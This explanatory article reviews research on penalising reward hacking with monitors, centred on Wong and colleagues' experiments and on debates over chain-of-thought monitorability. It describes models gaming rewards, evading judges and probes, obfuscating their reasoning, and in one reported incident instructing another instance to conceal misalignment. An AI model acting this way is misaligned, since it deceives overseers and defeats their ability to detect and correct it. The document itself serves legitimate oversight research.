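The judge was 86% accurate before training, but most of its mistakes were missed hacks, so the policy had almost no incentive to be honest even before it learned to evade the judge. This is a reason to look at missed hacks and false alarms separately. The weak incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy gives a stronger incentive to hack and still did no worse than the real ones.

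Evasion explains the rest, and it occurred with both real monitors. In the three runs that the researchers checked for evasion, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same programs. More capable judges kept more of their accuracy, although all the judges had performed similarly before training. The policy solved 19.4% of problems after training against the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% after training against the standard one.

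### Suppressing hacking and teaching evasion

If a penalty is not working, a developer could make it stronger. Wong and colleagues tried raising the penalty, flagging more attempts, and making the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. They measured the monitor's influence as the size of the average penalty relative to the other rewards during the first 20 steps.

Greater influence from the monitor went with less hacking (correlation −0.65). Weak or infrequent penalties did not prevent hacking, and the policy hacked without first learning to evade the monitor. Greater influence also went with more evasion of probes through changes in the policy's internal activity, but this correlation was much weaker (0.24 in size). With the strongest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, and the policy wrote only useless programs that the monitor did not flag. The researchers count this as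 another way of hacking the monitor.

A gentler option is to discard flagged attempts instead of penalising them. With probes, this prevented the internal changes completely, but hacking still spread through mistakes the probe had made from the start. Discarding hacks also doesn't teach the policy that anything is wrong with them, as the earlier experiment with perfect labels showed.

A successful run can also leave a monitor less informative. The researchers built a more specialised probe from the outputs of three runs that had hacked, and it suppressed hacking in new runs too. But the policy's internal activity shifted as much in those new runs as in runs where the ordinary probe had failed. This shift does not necessarily mean that the policy is concealing anything. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, but the probe flagged about 60% of its programs at the start.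 The shift gradually removed these false alarms. The same shift could make the probe miss real hacks later, but we cannot tell from a run without hacks.

For the other two tasks, the researchers combined several changes, which reduced hacking more than the original monitors had. They flagged more attempts and used easier problems. They also used a stronger judge in the runs with judges and discarded flagged attempts in the runs with probes. Easier problems can help because honest attempts earn more reward. In the programming task, an easier set reduced the share of unmonitored runs with hacking from 100% to 60%. With the biography probe, however, using easier problems and discarding flagged attempts each made the result slightly worse.

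| Task and monitor | Change in hacking rate compared with no monitor |
|---|---|
| Medical answers, improved probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical answers, improved judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, improved probe | −9 points |
| Biographies, improved judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of correct answers. In the biography task, the share of correct facts was 11% without a monitor and 32% with the improved judge, still below the 49% reached by training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues emphasise that no method completely prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring does not replace careful task design.

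These results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers already understood. The policy also wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the experiments do not directly test what happens when a developer penalises a policy's written reasoning.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act. A monitor can read it to learn about the policy's plans, which a score for the result does not show. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than a model that leaves its intention out.

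*Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* gives the main argument for keeping a policy's chain of thought out of the reward. If training penalises only outputs that reveal an intent to misbehave, it pushes the policy to remove signs of that intent from its outputs, but they may remain in its reasoning. Penalising the reasoning would push the policy to remove them there too.

Wong and colleagues cite two papers on this risk. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalising hacking detected in a model's reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to obfuscate its reasoning. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, by Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), extends the concern to monitors that see only outputs.

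The second result is more surprising, but credit assignment could explain it. Suppose a policy sometimes writes down a plan to hack and sometimes hacks without mentioning it. Suppose also that hacks are more obvious in programs that follow a written plan, so a monitor that reads only the programs flags 80% of those and 40% of the others. If a hack scores 1 and a flag subtracts 1, hacks with a written plan average 0.2 and hacks without one average 0.6. The score applies to every token in the attempt, including the reasoning, so training favours hacking without a written plan even though the monitor never reads the reasoning.

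Other parts of training might have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to hack programming tasks. The model trained with a KL penalty hacked while writing reasoning that did not match its output, and the one trained without it reasoned faithfully. A KL penalty discourages text that the starting model would rarely have written, which may include open plans to hack. But the researchers call their work preliminary, and two runs cannot establish the cause.

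OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In its tests, models that reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable, and reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. These tests covered ordinary training, so they do not show that reasoning would stay informative if developers penalised it.

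### Whether to train against a monitor

OpenAI has a company policy against letting its graders, the models whose scores inform the reward, judge the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would eventually reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

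Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority because Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely much on it. The same mistake would do more harm to a developer whose case for safety does depend on readable reasoning.

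People who want to keep monitors out of training argue that an overseer needs some source of evidence which the policy has not learned to influence. METR makes a version of this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches these would probably also catch more worrying tendencies. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, and says it could be more concerned if a future model showed far fewer visible faults.

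Its concern is easy to state as a formula. Leaving false alarms aside,

rate of alerts = rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected

If alerts fall from 10% of runs to 1%, misbehaviour may have become ten times rarer or detection ten times worse, and the alert rate alone is not enough to tell which. METR thinks worse detection is especially plausible because the incidents OpenAI reported included a model trying to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. It also says that ruling out worse detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

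The argument for training against monitors is that a warning prevents hacking only if someone acts on it. If a developer sees hacking in a training run but keeps rewarding it, the policy will keep learning to hack. People can stop the run or fix the task, but they can't do this for every loophole in a large run, and some loopholes are hard to close. Wong and colleagues' results partly support this position, since well-designed penalties removed most of the hacking in two of their tasks. The results don't support weak penalties as a compromise, because the policy learned nothing useful from them.

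The two sides have evidence about somewhat different things. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues give direct evidence that penalising reasoning can make it less informative. OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning suggests that limited exposure does not necessarily do obvious damage. The experiments on Qwen3-4B show that penalising outputs can reduce known hacks, but also that the monitor used for training becomes an unreliable measure of whether the penalties have worked.

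A developer could therefore train against one monitor and hold back another to check the result. This is sensible, but it works only if the two monitors have different weaknesses. The three judges not used in training showed most of the training judge's drop in accuracy. A monitor that reads reasoning may be a better check on one that reads outputs, although Drori and colleagues' result suggests that even this separation can fail. To find out whether the check works, the developer needs some cases where the truth is known independently of both monitors. Wong and colleagues had such cases because they could run every program against the real tests, but someone overseeing an agent on open-ended work would have to investigate a sample of its attempts by hand.
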